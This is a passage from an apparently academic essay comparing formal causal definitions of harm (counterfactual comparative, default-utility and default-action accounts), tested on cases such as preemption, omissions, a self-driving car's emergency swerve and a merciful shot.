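The drone may still have made the right choice. Beckers and colleagues treat a judgment of harm as morally neutral, since forest fires also cause harm. A designer who wants the drone to avoid harm still has to decide whether it should avoid direct harm or total harm. Suppose each camp is equally likely to be the target. For each refugee, bombing has an expected utility of 0.5 and an expected direct harm of 0.5, while holding fire scores 0 on both. If the program subtracts direct harm from expected utility with a weight above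 1, it holds fire, and all the refugees die. If it subtracts total harm instead, bombing carries no penalty, however likely the refugees are to be in the target camp.

### The philosophers' own repairs

Derek Parfit suggested that events can harm a person together, and Feit later defended the idea. *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* states the principle as follows: several events together harm someone if they are the smallest group such that she would have been better off had none of them occurred. In the heating example, either the cold house or the virus alone would have made the frail resident ill, so together they harm her.

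Halpern's definition gives the same result if the modeller makes the virus a separate variable. Neither the heating nor the virus passes AC2 alone, because if only one is changed, the other still makes her ill. Changing both keeps her well, so the two together are a cause. They also satisfy AC3, the minimality condition, because changing either one alone is not enough. Feit's "smallest group" thus has the same role as AC3. The two accounts differ on Batman's case. Halpern's definition identifies the heart attack alone as a cause, so AC3 rules out the pair. Feit's principle requires both events, even though the cannonball hit a corpse.

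*Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* argues that such groups make nobody worse off. Two events fail to occur together if just one of them is missing, and in that case the resident still falls ill. Anyone who calls the pair harmful must give up the idea that a harm makes a difference to its victim, which was much of the appeal of the counterfactual comparative account.

Immerman changes the baseline instead. On his account, you harm someone if and only if you leave her worse off than if you had done nothing. He begins with a case from Alastair Norcross in which the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher, Phil. Knight has learned to manage his anger, and if he had not choked Phil he would have dismembered him. The choking is therefore not a harm when compared with what Knight would otherwise have done, but it is a harm on Immerman's account, which compares it with leaving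 Phil in peace. His account is in effect the default-action definition, with doing nothing as the default and no paths blocked.

Immerman's account therefore agrees with total harm when the second cause is another person. He imagines two gangsters from rival gangs who have orders to kill the same politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would otherwise have done so. If the killer had done nothing, the politician would still have died, so on Immerman's account the killer did not harm him.

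Immerman admits that this may seem wrong at first, but he compares it with a failed rescue. Someone pushes a pedestrian out of the path of one car, and a car coming the other way kills her. He thinks the push did not harm her, and he cannot see how the killing could be a harm if the push was not. On the default-utility definition, both are strict harms. Beckers and colleagues could reply that the rescuer harmed the pedestrian but is not to blame.

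Immerman has a better argument against strict harm, though he does not use it for that purpose. Suppose someone is about to be killed, and you kill her first. Immerman finds it strange to hold that you harm her greatly if the two deaths are exactly alike, but not at all if yours is slightly less painful. Strict harm also changes abruptly with a small difference in pain. If Batman's heart attack hurts a little less than the cannonball would have, and so has a utility of 0.01, H3 fails, and the heart attack still harms him but no longer strictly harms him.

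Johansson and Risberg object in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that Immerman's account fails when an agent does several things at once. If Knight hums while he chokes Phil, for example, the humming seems to count as a harm, because Phil would have been better off if Knight had done nothing at all. A causal model can avoid this by giving the humming its own variable, so that an intervention that stops the humming leaves the choking as it was.

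Other philosophers use the agent's intentions or the conversation to choose the comparison. According to Immerman, Hanna asks what would have happened if Knight had not acted on the intention to hurt Phil. Immerman replies with a case in which Knight believes that being hit with a baseball bat makes people better. Without the intention to hurt Phil, Knight would have hit him with a bat to help him, which would have been worse than the choking. Klocksiem uses the conversation to determine the relevant alternative, much as Richens and colleagues expect the context of a question to suggest a default. But the choking still seems harmful even when a speaker makes it explicit that Knight would otherwise have dismembered Phil. A user of the default-action definition avoids that problem by stating the default herself.

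*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the problem to applying one criterion to every act, when only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. Its approach is closer to choosing a default than to Halpern's test, because it narrows the alternatives rather than holding facts fixed.

Johansson and Risberg doubt that such repairs can work. In a 2019 article that Immerman quotes, they found faults in every reply to the preemption problem that they examined, and concluded that philosophers should probably abandon the counterfactual comparative account rather than modify it further. Adam Wingårdh, by contrast, holds that objections from special cases have limited force, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). That may be true of cases involving cannonballs, but preemption also covers half of the deaths from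 treatment 2, and a program meant to avoid harm has to score those deaths.

### What the repair depends on

The verdict on Batman depends on *S* and *K*, the two variables that Beckers and colleagues added. In the model with only *H*, *C* and *D*, holding a variable fixed does not help. The cannonball hits him, so with *C* held at 1 he dies whatever his heart does, and the heart attack alone is neither a cause of his death nor a harm to him. Adding *S* and *K* changes the verdict because their equations record whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him.

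Beckers and colleagues say that a causal model forces people to state the causal structure they disagree about, but they do not claim that the model alone settles whether harm occurred. This is a good defence of the method in a courtroom, where two sides can argue over the model. The defence is weaker when a program uses the model, because someone has to decide in advance that it should record how people die as well as whether they do.

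The result in Knight's case depends on a similar modelling choice. If one variable covers everything Knight might do to Phil, the modeller can make leaving Phil alone the default, and the choking is a harm. If choking and dismembering are separate variables, and Knight dismembers Phil whenever he does not choke him, then the default of not choking leads to dismemberment, which is worse, and the total harm is 0.

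Adding a variable to a model can also create a harm. Suppose that Alice decides not to rob Bob, and Eve robs him instead. In the model with three variables, Alice's restraint does not cause Bob's loss, because he would also have lost his clubs if she had robbed him. Now suppose we split her action into two variables, a decision, to which Eve reacts, and a theft, which follows from the decision. If we hold the theft at 0, its actual value, and change the decision, Eve stays away and Bob keeps his clubs. According to this model, Alice strictly harmed Bob by deciding not to rob him. Richens and colleagues use the same pattern in one of their counterexamples, about a drowning soldier.

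Beckers and colleagues concede that actual causation is not a fully solved problem. They describe two soldiers waiting for an officer's order to shoot. One is loyal, and the other is an enemy spy who will do the opposite of what he is told, so the victim dies either way. If the officer gives the order, it sounds right to say that he caused the death. If he does not, the claim that he caused it sounds much less plausible, although the causal structure is the same. One could distinguish the cases by appealing to norms about giving orders, but Beckers and colleagues set the matter aside as a problem about causation in general.

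Andreas and Guenther (2022) would replace the test. They remove from the model the information about whether the effect occurs, then ask whether it will occur if the cause does. They claim this handles more cases than any test that, like AC2, looks for dependence while holding some facts fixed. Beckers and colleagues write that most of their analysis would apply unchanged to other definitions of actual causation. But two programs that share H1, H2 and H3 could still reach different results about a particular death because they used different definitions of "causes".

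Halpern's test also takes more computation than the but-for test, which needs one recalculation for each alternative action. AC2 may need one for every set of variables that the investigator could hold fixed, and 20 variables form more than a million sets. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect most models used for this purpose to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt that, since even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. Their own definition doesn't require this search, because the user decides which paths to block.

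## Golf clubs and an unpaid tip: harm or failure to benefit

The counterfactual comparative account fails to count some harms in cases of preemption, but in cases of omission it implies harm where there seems to be none. In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them for himself. If he had not decided to keep them, Robin would have received the clubs and been better off, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Yet Batman seems merely to have failed to benefit him. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) counts such cases among the most serious challenges to the account.

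The formal version needs only two variables. Let *G* be 1 if Batman gives Robin the clubs and 0 if he keeps them. Let *O* be 1 if Robin ends up with the clubs and 0 if he does not, so that *O* = *G*, and let Robin's utility equal *O*. All three conditions then hold:

- C1: *G* = 0 and *O* = 0 both actually occur.
- C2: Setting *G* to 1 would have made *O* equal to 1.
- C3: The actual utility, 0, is lower than the alternative utility, 1.

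If the model has a variable for a neighbour who also owns a spare set, she harms Robin too.

Hanna denies that the philosophical account makes it harmful not to give someone a present, because not giving one is arguably not an event. Even a decision not to give one may be harmless on the account. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. In the closest world without that decision, Batman may never have considered the idea, and Robin still has no Batmobile. This defence isn't available in a causal model, where an omission is one value of a variable and an intervention changes it to another. Beckers and colleagues want omissions to count, so that someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't can be a cause of harm. As a result, the formal version of the account has a worse omission problem than the original.

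### An excused action and an excused outcome

Richens and colleagues take keeping the clubs as the default action. This is also the actual action, so the outcome under the default is the actual outcome. Every term in the formula for harm therefore compares a utility with itself, and the harm is 0. This holds for any utility function, even if Robin's happiness depends entirely on the clubs.

Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at 0, the utility of having no clubs. Batman caused Robin to go without clubs, so condition H2 holds. But condition H1 requires the actual utility to be below the default, and Robin's actual utility is also 0, so Batman does not harm Robin.

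The default action determines which of one agent's actions count as harmless, while the default utility determines which outcomes do, whoever brings them about. The two can therefore disagree, for instance when the clubs would also have protected Robin from a robber, or when several people fail to help. Richens and colleagues imagine a bystander with no duty of care who decides not to treat a patient, who then dies. They conclude that the bystander does no harm if no treatment is the default, but add that his failure to help may still be morally reprehensible.

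Now suppose the patient's own doctor is also there and does nothing, though either she or the bystander could have saved him. Under the default-action definition, the doctor can have a different default from the bystander, so that she harms the patient and the bystander does not. The default-utility definition has only one default for the patient's outcome, so either both of them harm him (if the default is survival) or neither does (if it is death). Beckers and colleagues could accept that both harm him, since they do not treat harm as a form of blame. They could also distinguish the doctor from the bystander by adding norms to the test of causation, as they note other researchers have done.

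### The prepaid order, the caddy and the waiter

A few extra facts can turn a failure to benefit into a harm. Richens and colleagues add that Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob is a customer who has already paid for his clubs. Alice does not give him the clubs. The natural default is now that she hands them over, in which case Bob would certainly have had them, so the harm is 1.

Beckers and colleagues change the story of Batman and Robin. Batman is now a professional golfer, and Robin has been his reliable caddy for many years. Batman has bought Robin a set of clubs at the start of every season, but this year he doesn't. A plausible default utility is Robin's utility from having new clubs. With that default, H1 holds and Batman harms Robin.

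Beckers and colleagues also give a more everyday example, in which Batman considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. They find it natural to say that Batman harmed the waiter if this happens in the United States, where waiters almost always get tips and depend on them for much of their income. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip, and Batman does not harm the waiter.

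With suitable defaults, the two definitions agree on all of these cases:

| Case | Reason to expect the benefit | Default action | Default utility | Harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps his clubs | none | keep them | 0 | no |
| Clerk withholds a prepaid order | the customer has paid | hand them over | 1 | yes |
| Golfer gives his caddy nothing | new clubs every season | give a set | 1 | yes |
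| Diner leaves no tip, United States | waiters almost always get one | tip | 1 | yes |
| Diner leaves no tip, parts of Europe | none | do not tip | 0 | no |

### Why causal structure and utility are not enough

Suppose a function takes a causal model, a context and a utility function, and returns whether an action causes harm. For Batman's clubs, the inputs contain one action, one outcome, the equation *O* = *G* and the utilities 0 and 1. The inputs for the American waiter are the same except for the names. Changing the names should not affect the result, so the function must give the same answer in both cases. If Batman does not harm Robin but the American diner does harm the waiter, then any function with these inputs, however complicated, is wrong about one of the cases.

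Beckers and colleagues conclude that a definition of harm needs additional structure, and they use a default utility to provide it. The default action serves the same purpose in the default-action definition.

Adding a variable for Bob's payment would make the shop's model different from Batman's. It would not change the comparison between the two outcomes, because Bob has paid whether or not he gets the clubs. A function could use the difference between the models, but its author would still have to supply the missing input, in the form of a rule that paying for clubs, unlike admiring them in the window, gives someone a claim to them.

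Adjusting the utilities is not enough either. A caddy who counted on new clubs will be disappointed, and an American waiter may need the money more than a European one. These facts make the losses larger in the cases that seem harmful, but Robin still has a loss in the original case, so C3 still holds there. Hanna considers a threshold, under which only a large enough loss counts as harm. A threshold could avoid the result that Batman harms Robin, but it would also imply that a clerk who withholds a cheap order does no harm, and that a millionaire who changes her mind about giving a stranger a fortune harms him.

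The argument assumes that the verdicts differ. Some philosophers think that Batman harmed Robin, and they can still define harm as a function of causal structure and utility alone.

### Whether the default makes harm a moral notion

Richens and colleagues choose their defaults by asking what Alice has an ethical obligation to do, so basing duties on their definition of harm would be circular. Suppose a program runs the golf shop, its only rule is not to harm customers, and its default action is whatever it owes them. If it owes Bob the clubs, withholding them harms him and breaks the rule; otherwise, withholding them is harmless and allowed. The rule is consistent with both assumptions, so the program can't use it to determine whether it owes Bob the clubs.

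A moral default can also rule out obvious harms. Bradley and Hanna object to moralized accounts of harm because people can harm others permissibly, for example in self-defence. If the default were always the right action, a woman who rightly broke an attacker's arm would not have harmed him.

The circularity disappears if the default is only what usually happens. A program could estimate the waiter's chance of a tip, for example, without any moral premise. But usual treatment is a poor standard for people who are usually treated badly. If a gang robs a shopkeeper every Friday, robbery is the gang's default action and losing his takings is the shopkeeper's default outcome, so the next robbery would not harm him under either definition.

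A better way to avoid circularity is to base the clerk's duty on something other than harm. She owes Bob the clubs because he paid for them, and one can establish that without the concept of harm. The definition then measures what he loses when she breaks her obligation. It does not explain why she had the obligation, so the rule against harm cannot be the foundation of all her duties.

Richens and colleagues answer a related criticism by saying that their default action is only a baseline for comparison, not the morally preferable action. On this view, Alice's obligations only help us guess which comparison a speaker has in mind. This also avoids the circularity, but "do no harm" is then an incomplete instruction until someone specifies the baseline.

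Beckers and colleagues accuse Richens and colleagues of confusing harm with blame, yet they justify their own default partly by saying that nothing in the story suggests Robin is entitled to expect golf clubs. Their position still differs somewhat, because a default utility concerns how a person fares rather than how an agent ought to act. For example, a forest fire can leave someone worse off than he was entitled to expect, even though a fire has no obligations. The circularity returns only if a person's entitlement consists in what other people must do for him.

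Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default, and they regard disagreement about it as a feature of the definition. In their example, a doctor euthanizes a patient in great pain. They attribute disagreement about whether she harms him to disagreement about the appropriate default. But their own conditions suggest that much of the disagreement may be about the patient's utilities, or about what else the doctor could have done. If the only alternative is that he lives on in pain, and that is worse for him than death, H2 fails and no default can make the euthanasia a harm. The default matters only if he would have been better off alive, either in pain or with some relief that the doctor could have given him.

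This supports their broader claim that the definition helps people find where they disagree. It also makes the golf-club cases weak evidence for either definition, because in each case the researchers chose the default that gave the verdict they wanted. A fairer test would fix the default first and then change the case.

### Accepting that Batman harmed Robin

Hanna argues that Batman does harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, the verdict that the definitions were designed to avoid. He uses Bradley's version of the story, in which Batman buys the clubs for Robin and the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. In his view, the Joker harms Robin by preventing him from getting a benefit. But the Joker affects Robin only by changing Batman's mind, so his persuasion could not harm Robin unless Batman's change of mind did too. Hanna concludes that both harm Robin, if only slightly, and attributes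 the contrary intuition to the moral bias that Bradley described.

Hanna's argument fails under the default-action definition. If the Joker's default is to say nothing and Batman's is to keep the clubs, the Joker harms Robin and Batman does not. Under the default-utility definition, Hanna is right that either both harm Robin or neither does. Both do if the default is that Robin has clubs, and neither does if the default is that he has none.

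Klocksiem tries to show that the giver does no harm by considering how firmly he intended to give. Archie buys a hat for Jughead but decides to keep it. Klocksiem says Archie was probably never going to hand it over, so his decision made no difference to Jughead. Hanna accepts this if Archie's reasons were selfish. But suppose Archie kept the hat because a fashion critic mocked it and he worried that Jughead wouldn't like it. Archie might easily have ignored the critic and given Jughead the hat, so here his change of mind did harm Jughead.

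Hanna also denies that preemption refutes the account. He distinguishes overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Batman's heart attack harms him in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of his future, but it does not harm him overall unless it is more painful than the cannonball would have been. Bradley grants that if Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably would not care which of the two killed him, and should not.

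The choking of Phil is harder for Hanna, because it does seem to harm Phil overall, even though Knight would otherwise have dismembered him. Hanna therefore revises the account. A free act now harms someone overall if they would have been better off in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act of that type, and the agent's most fundamental intention determines the type. Knight meant to restrain himself as well as to hurt Phil, but only the intention to hurt Phil explains both the choking and the dismemberment, so the comparison is with a world in which Knight does not try to hurt him. Hanna admits that this assumes, controversially, that people who act freely could have acted otherwise. The revised account also needs the agent's intention as an input, in addition to causal structure and the victim's utility.

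Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, likewise argues that the supposed failures to benefit are harms, which he calls preventive harms, and thinks that the contrary intuition can be explained away. Both he and Hanna must then explain why such harms seem to matter so little. Hanna accepts that when the Joker talks Batman out of giving Robin a large sum of money, Batman's change of mind harms Robin greatly. But he denies that this gives Batman a strong reason not to change his mind, because the account measures the size of a harm and not its moral importance. Feit holds that his conclusion fits a variety of plausible views about the moral significance of harm. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence fails. In the book *Bad things* (2023), Feit defends and extends the counterfactual comparative account. According to the description at Book Land AU,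 he questions whether there are strong reasons against harming as such.

Giving up those strong reasons has a practical consequence for a program that is supposed to avoid harm. On the formal version of the account, any shortfall from the best available outcome is a harm. In a given context, let *B* be the person's utility under the best available action and *U* her utility under the action that the program is considering. The harm is *B* − *U*. If the program subtracts harm from utility with a positive weight *k*, the action's score is

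*U* − *k*(*B* − *U*) = (1 + *k*)*U* − *kB*.

Since *B* is the same for every action, the program ranks the actions as it would by utility alone. Averaging over contexts does not change this, so the penalty for harm never affects what the program does. The two drugs with the same survival rate, for example, tie again, because with either one 16% of patients die who would have lived under another option. For the penalty to make a difference, the designer would have to apply it to a narrower class of harms, and she would need something like a default to pick out that class.

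## A car that hits a fence to avoid a worse crash

Some actions injure a person while saving him from something worse. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart had recommended that the manufacturer, not the driver, should be legally responsible for crashes. Under the standard that manufacturers based on this recommendation, the driver does not have to watch the road. When a situation needs his attention, the car alerts him and gives him 10 seconds to take control.

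Bob is in a self-driving car on a highway when it detects a stationary car ahead. Handing control to Bob would take 10 seconds, but the cars will collide within 8. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured both drivers much more severely. Bob still claims that the car harmed him, and that if it had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming traffic, passed the stationary car and returned to his lane unhurt.

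Beckers and colleagues assume that the manufacturer has limited the car to two actions in such an emergency. Let *F* be 1 if it steers into the fence and 0 if it does nothing. *C* is 1 if there is a stationary car ahead, *FH* is 1 if Bob's car hits the fence, and *CH* is 1 if it hits the stationary car. *O* is the outcome for Bob, and its value is also his utility. The equations are:

- *F* = *C*. The car steers into the fence exactly when there is a stationary car ahead.
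- *FH* = *F*.
- *CH* = *C* and not-*FH*. Hitting the fence prevents the collision.
- *O* = 0.5 if *FH* = 1; *O* = 0 if *CH* = 1 and *FH* = 0; *O* = 1 if both are 0.

| Change to the model | *FH* | *CH* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (what actually happened) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car does nothing, *CH* held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default utility is 1, Bob's utility when unhurt, then his actual utility of 0.5 is lower and H1 holds. H2 requires a better outcome that steering prevented. The collision did not actually happen, so the investigator can hold *CH* at 0 while changing *F* to 0, which leaves Bob unhurt. Steering rather than doing nothing therefore caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, so the car harmed Bob.

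Steering into the fence did not strictly harm Bob. H3 compares his actual utility with what it would have been if the car had done nothing, with no variable held fixed. The collision would then have happened, giving him a utility of 0. Hitting the fence gave him 0.5, so H3 fails. The formal version of the counterfactual comparative account implies that there was no harm of any kind, because steering left Bob better off than the only alternative.

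The manufacturer could then admit that its policy harmed Bob and argue that it was justified. Beckers and colleagues point out that this defence is always available when an action harms someone, but does not strictly harm her, relative to some alternative, because the alternative would have strictly harmed her. Doing nothing, for example, would have left Bob at 0, which is below both the default and the 0.5 that steering would have given him.

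H3 therefore affects what a program that has to obey a rule may do. A rule against causing harm would forbid both of the car's actions, while a rule against causing strict harm forbids only doing nothing, so the car steers into the fence. Even the weaker rule can forbid every option, as it does for the mother who must choose between her children, because either choice causes strict harm.

H3 also brings strict harm close to the counterfactual comparative account, which strict harm was supposed to improve on. When the actual outcome is below the default and the action is compared with a single alternative, both definitions imply that the action harmed the person if the alternative would have been better for her, and neither does if it would have been worse. They can disagree only when the two utilities are equal, as they were for Batman's heart attack and the cannonball.

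Beckers and colleagues write that harm and strict harm rarely differ. They differ only when the action passes Halpern's test against a better outcome that the alternative would not in fact have produced, and the actual outcome falls between that better outcome and the one the alternative would have produced. Yet they also write that situations like Bob's are bound to arise frequently when people use autonomous systems. The second claim seems more likely, because any emergency manoeuvre that replaces a serious injury with a slight one meets these conditions, provided that the model has a variable for the averted accident.

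Some philosophers think there is no harm in such cases. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, argue that causal accounts avoid several counterexamples to the counterfactual comparative account but fail on close variants of them. One of their cases, "Many Threats", is essentially the same as Bob's, according to Beckers and colleagues. Carlson and colleagues think this case involves no harm, and they use it as a counterexample to the simplest causal-counterfactual account, which implies that it does. They think Bontly's contrastive version gives the right answer because the case involves no contrastive causation. By Halpern's test, however, the case does involve contrastive causation, as the last row of the table shows. Carlson and colleagues do not define causation, so Beckers and colleagues cannot reconstruct how they reached the opposite result.

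### The option of alerting Bob

Bob thinks that the car strictly harmed him, and he can express this by giving *F* a third value, 2, for alerting the driver. *FH* is now 1 exactly when *F* is 1. If he is right about his driving, alerting him prevents both crashes, so

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*F* ← 2](*O* = 1).

The comparison between steering and alerting satisfies H2 without holding anything fixed, and it satisfies H3 because 0.5 is less than 1. The car therefore strictly harmed Bob in this model, but not in the manufacturer's model, which has only two options. Beckers and colleagues claim only that the definition shows exactly what the dispute is about, and they do not try to settle it.

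The manufacturer could instead include the third option and claim that Bob would still have been reaching for the wheel when the cars collided. Alerting him would then lead to an outcome of 0, and H3 would fail for that alternative too. Bob and the manufacturer would agree about the options but disagree about an equation. Ten seconds is an allowance for drivers in general, and Bob may need only four. An investigator could test his reactions, but would find it harder to test whether he could have survived a swerve into oncoming traffic.

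If she can only estimate Bob's chances, the default-action definition gives degrees of harm and benefit. Suppose the default is to alert Bob, and he would then have escaped unhurt with probability 0.3 and otherwise hit the stationary car. The harm of steering is 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15, and the benefit is 0.7 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.35. On the default-utility definition, the car certainly harmed Bob, and there is a 30% chance that it strictly harmed him.

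The two-option model is also weak because the manufacturer decided what the car could do. If only programmed actions count as alternatives, a manufacturer can avoid causing strict harm by deleting the safer ones. A modeller can prevent this by adding a variable for the design decision, where the alternative is a car that alerts its driver even when fewer than 10 seconds remain. If Bob is right about his driving, the manufacturer's decision strictly harmed him, even if the car took the best action available to it.

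### A lesser theft and a merciful shot

Richens and colleagues present two cases that involve the same problem. In one, two thieves, Alice and Eve, are stalking Bob, who has $2, in a marketplace. Eve, the more skilful thief, is about to take both dollars. Alice notices her, moves first and takes $1. Bob realises that someone has robbed him and calls for the police, so Eve can no longer rob him. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and intends to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve and has no clear shot at her, but she can see Bob. She shoots him, and he dies painlessly.

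Most people would probably say that Alice harms Bob by robbing him. Carlson and colleagues argue that she does not harm him by shooting him, as Richens and colleagues report. But the two cases have the same causal model. *E* is 1 if Eve is present and *A* is 1 if Alice acts. *AB* is 1 if Alice robs or shoots Bob, and *EB* is 1 if Eve robs or tortures him. *Y* is Bob's utility, which is 2 if neither of them gets to him, 1 if Alice does and 0 if Eve does. The equations are:

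- *A* = *E*.
- *AB* = *A*.
- *EB* = *E* and not-*AB*.
- *Y* = *AB* + 2(1 − *AB*)(1 − *EB*).

These are also the equations for Bob's car, with different variable names and the utilities doubled. Alice's action corresponds to steering into the fence, and Eve's corresponds to the collision.

The default action in both cases is for Alice to do nothing. Eve then gets to Bob, which gives *Y* = 0, so the total harm is max{0, 0 − 1} = 0. To calculate the direct harm, we block the arrow from *AB* to *EB*. Eve still behaves as if Alice had acted, so *EB* = 0. Since *AB* = 0 as well, *Y* = 2, and the direct harm is max{0, 2 − 1} = 1. The theft and the shot have the same equations, so they have the same total harm and direct harm.

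Neither measure matches intuition in both cases, since total harm doesn't register the theft as harmful and direct harm counts the shot as harmful. Richens and colleagues conclude that people are asking different questions about the two cases, one about direct harm for the theft and one about total harm for the shot. They consider total harm the right measure for the shot because Alice fired precisely for the effect on Eve. They accept that the shot has a direct harm of 1, and that shooting someone is in that sense intrinsically harmful, but say this is not the morally relevant harm.

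They also cite psychological research by Waldmann and Dieterich, who found that people are more likely to attribute harm to someone who causes it directly than to someone who causes it as a side effect. This supports the general idea that causal paths affect judgments of harm. But it cannot explain the difference between the theft and the shot, because Alice acts directly on Bob in both.

The appeal to Alice's reason for firing is also doubtful. If she hated Bob and were glad of an excuse to kill him, she would no longer be firing to spare him the torture. On this reasoning, the relevant measure would change to direct harm and she would have harmed him, even though the shot does exactly the same to Bob. This supports the complaint that Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame, which Beckers and colleagues make using the merciful shot as an example.

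The default-utility definition does not distinguish the two cases either. If the default is 2, Alice harms Bob in both cases but does not strictly harm him in either, so the thief can offer the same defence as the car's manufacturer. With a lower default for the captive, the shot would not count as harm, but that default would be hard to justify, since he is surely as entitled to his life as the man in the marketplace is to his $2.

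A better explanation is that the thief had an option that the shooter lacked. A thief who is close enough to pick Bob's pocket is close enough to warn him about Eve, or to hand the dollar back once Eve has gone. Either way, Bob would still have $2. The shooter had no similar option because she was too far away to stop Eve. The two cases have the same model only because *A* has two values in both.

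If we give the thief's *A* a third value for warning Bob, she strictly harms him, just as the car did in Bob's model. The shooter still does not strictly harm the captive. The default-action definition also distinguishes the two cases if the default is a warning in the marketplace and holding fire in the shooting. The total harm is then 1 for the theft and 0 for the shot, and we don't have to block a path. A thief who could do nothing except take the dollar could still defend herself as the shooter does. That seems acceptable, because Bob would be a dollar better off than without her, and we could still blame her for her greed.

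### Who chooses the paths

In their first paper on the subject, Beckers and colleagues objected that the choice of paths gives the modeller considerable freedom to tailor the result, and they asked for a more principled way to choose. The theft example shows that she has this freedom even if she accepts every equation in the two-option model and never changes the default action.

| Arrow blocked | Bob's money in the comparison | Result for the theft |
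|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | benefit of 1 |
| from *AB* to *EB* | $2 | harm of 1 |
| from *AB* to *Y* | $1 | neither harm nor benefit |

In the last row, Bob's equation still contains *AB* = 1, so he has $1 whatever Eve does. The modeller can therefore report the same theft as a harm, as a benefit or as neither, although she cannot produce arbitrary numbers.

Richens and colleagues reply that the paths are part of the question being asked, and they repeat their comparison with treatment effects. They say the default utility is the same kind of input. They also deny that they use paths to make up for the limitations of but-for causation, but the but-for test fails in the first example where they need a path, Alice's robbery of Bob's golf clubs.

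The comparison with treatment effects is a good defence of the formula. Asking whether Bob was worse off because Alice acted is different from asking what her act did to him, setting aside its effect on Eve, and both questions have correct answers. A researcher who reports a direct effect tells her readers which paths she excluded, so they can judge whether that effect answers their question.

Saying that the harm to count depends on the question is a weaker defence when the definition has to guide a decision, because a designer needs to know which harm to count. Bob's car faces the same problem as the drone. If its default is doing nothing and it puts a weight above 1 on direct harm, it would do nothing and hit the stationary car, whereas if it used total harm, it would steer into the fence.

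Richens and colleagues suggest excluding the paths that run through other people's actions when measuring an action's intrinsic harm. This gives a harm of 1 for the theft and also for the shot, although they prefer to use total harm for the shot. It gives 0 for Bob's car and for Batman's heart attack, even though the car has the same equations as the theft and the shot.

Beckers and colleagues leave the modeller free to choose the variables, the options and the default utility, so their objection applies partly to their own definition. But after that, under AC2 she cannot choose what to hold fixed, because a single suitable set of variables is enough for causation. Some of the remaining choices are also easier to settle than the choice of path. Evidence about Bob's reactions is relevant to whether alerting him would have helped, whereas two people can agree on every fact about the theft and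 still choose different paths. Beckers and colleagues therefore have the better argument on this point, at least where the definition is meant for deciding legal claims or controlling machines.

### Tear gas and the closest alternative

The manufacturer's defence relied on what the car would otherwise have done. A case from Carlson and colleagues shows why this is risky. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, which would have been worse for Batman, but he could also have left Batman alone.

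The Joker seems to have harmed Batman, but the counterfactual comparative account implies that he did not, because Batman would have been worse off if the Joker had not done what he did. Johansson and Risberg use the case as a counterexample to that account. In a note, they mention a referee's suggestion that it is not really a case of preemption, since it does not involve two potential causes, one of which prevents the other from having its effect. They reply that it is still a counterexample.

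The account goes wrong here because it compares the Joker's act with the closest world in which he does not spray exactly one eye. That world keeps as much of the actual world as possible, including his determination to hurt Batman, so in it he sprays both eyes. Under such a rule, an agent's intention to do something worse can excuse what he does. If the Joker had been less cruel and would otherwise have left Batman alone, the same spray would have counted as a harm.

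Beckers and colleagues use one variable for the number of eyes the Joker sprays, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Suppose that Batman's utility is 1 with gas in neither eye, 0.5 with gas in one and 0 with gas in both, and that the default is 1. Their definition allows a comparison with any value of the variable, so it does not matter which alternative is closest. Batman's utility would have been 1 if the Joker had sprayed neither eye, so the Joker harmed him, and strictly harmed him. Showing this does not require holding other facts fixed.

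Comparing an act with its closest alternative can also make a benefit look like a harm, as it did with the second of Batman's four buttons. In a similar case from Johansson and Risberg, Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, but would otherwise have given him an even better one. Using a default avoids the conclusion that the gift harmed Robin. If the default utility is Robin's utility with no clubs, his actual utility is above it, so H1 fails. If the default action is to give him nothing, the gift benefits him.

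Carlson and colleagues found a similar problem in causal accounts that compare states instead of events. In their variant, the Joker sprays Batman in one eye, having only enough tear gas for one. The Riddler also has a can and is tempted to spray the other eye, but decides that Batman has suffered enough. If the Joker had not sprayed, the Riddler would have left Batman alone. But the closest alternative to having gas in exactly one eye is having it in both, because the Riddler came so close to spraying. So if harm requires that Batman would have been better off out of his actual state, the Joker did him no harm.

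Beckers and colleagues avoid this by changing what the Joker does and working out the result from the equations. They hold fixed that the Riddler does not spray, so Batman has no gas in either eye. Holding this fixed is unnecessary, since the Riddler would not have sprayed anyway. They think several of the cases that Carlson and colleagues consider problematic arise from relying on similarity between worlds.

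The same reasoning weakens the manufacturer's claim that the car would otherwise have done nothing. The Joker could similarly claim that he would otherwise have sprayed both eyes, but in each case a better alternative may have been available. The manufacturer has a stronger argument if it can show that Bob could not have taken control in 8 seconds, since alerting him would then have been no better than doing nothing.

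## A drowning soldier and a refunded theft: counterexamples to the default utility

The default-utility definition finds harm whenever holding some suitable set of facts fixed would reveal it, because one such set is enough for causation. Richens and colleagues think the definition finds too much harm. They accept that an action harms someone only if it actually causes a bad outcome, but they deny that causing a bad outcome is enough. They proposed the rival definition and had reason to look for cases that favour it, so their counterexamples need checking against the equations.

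### The officer and the two snipers

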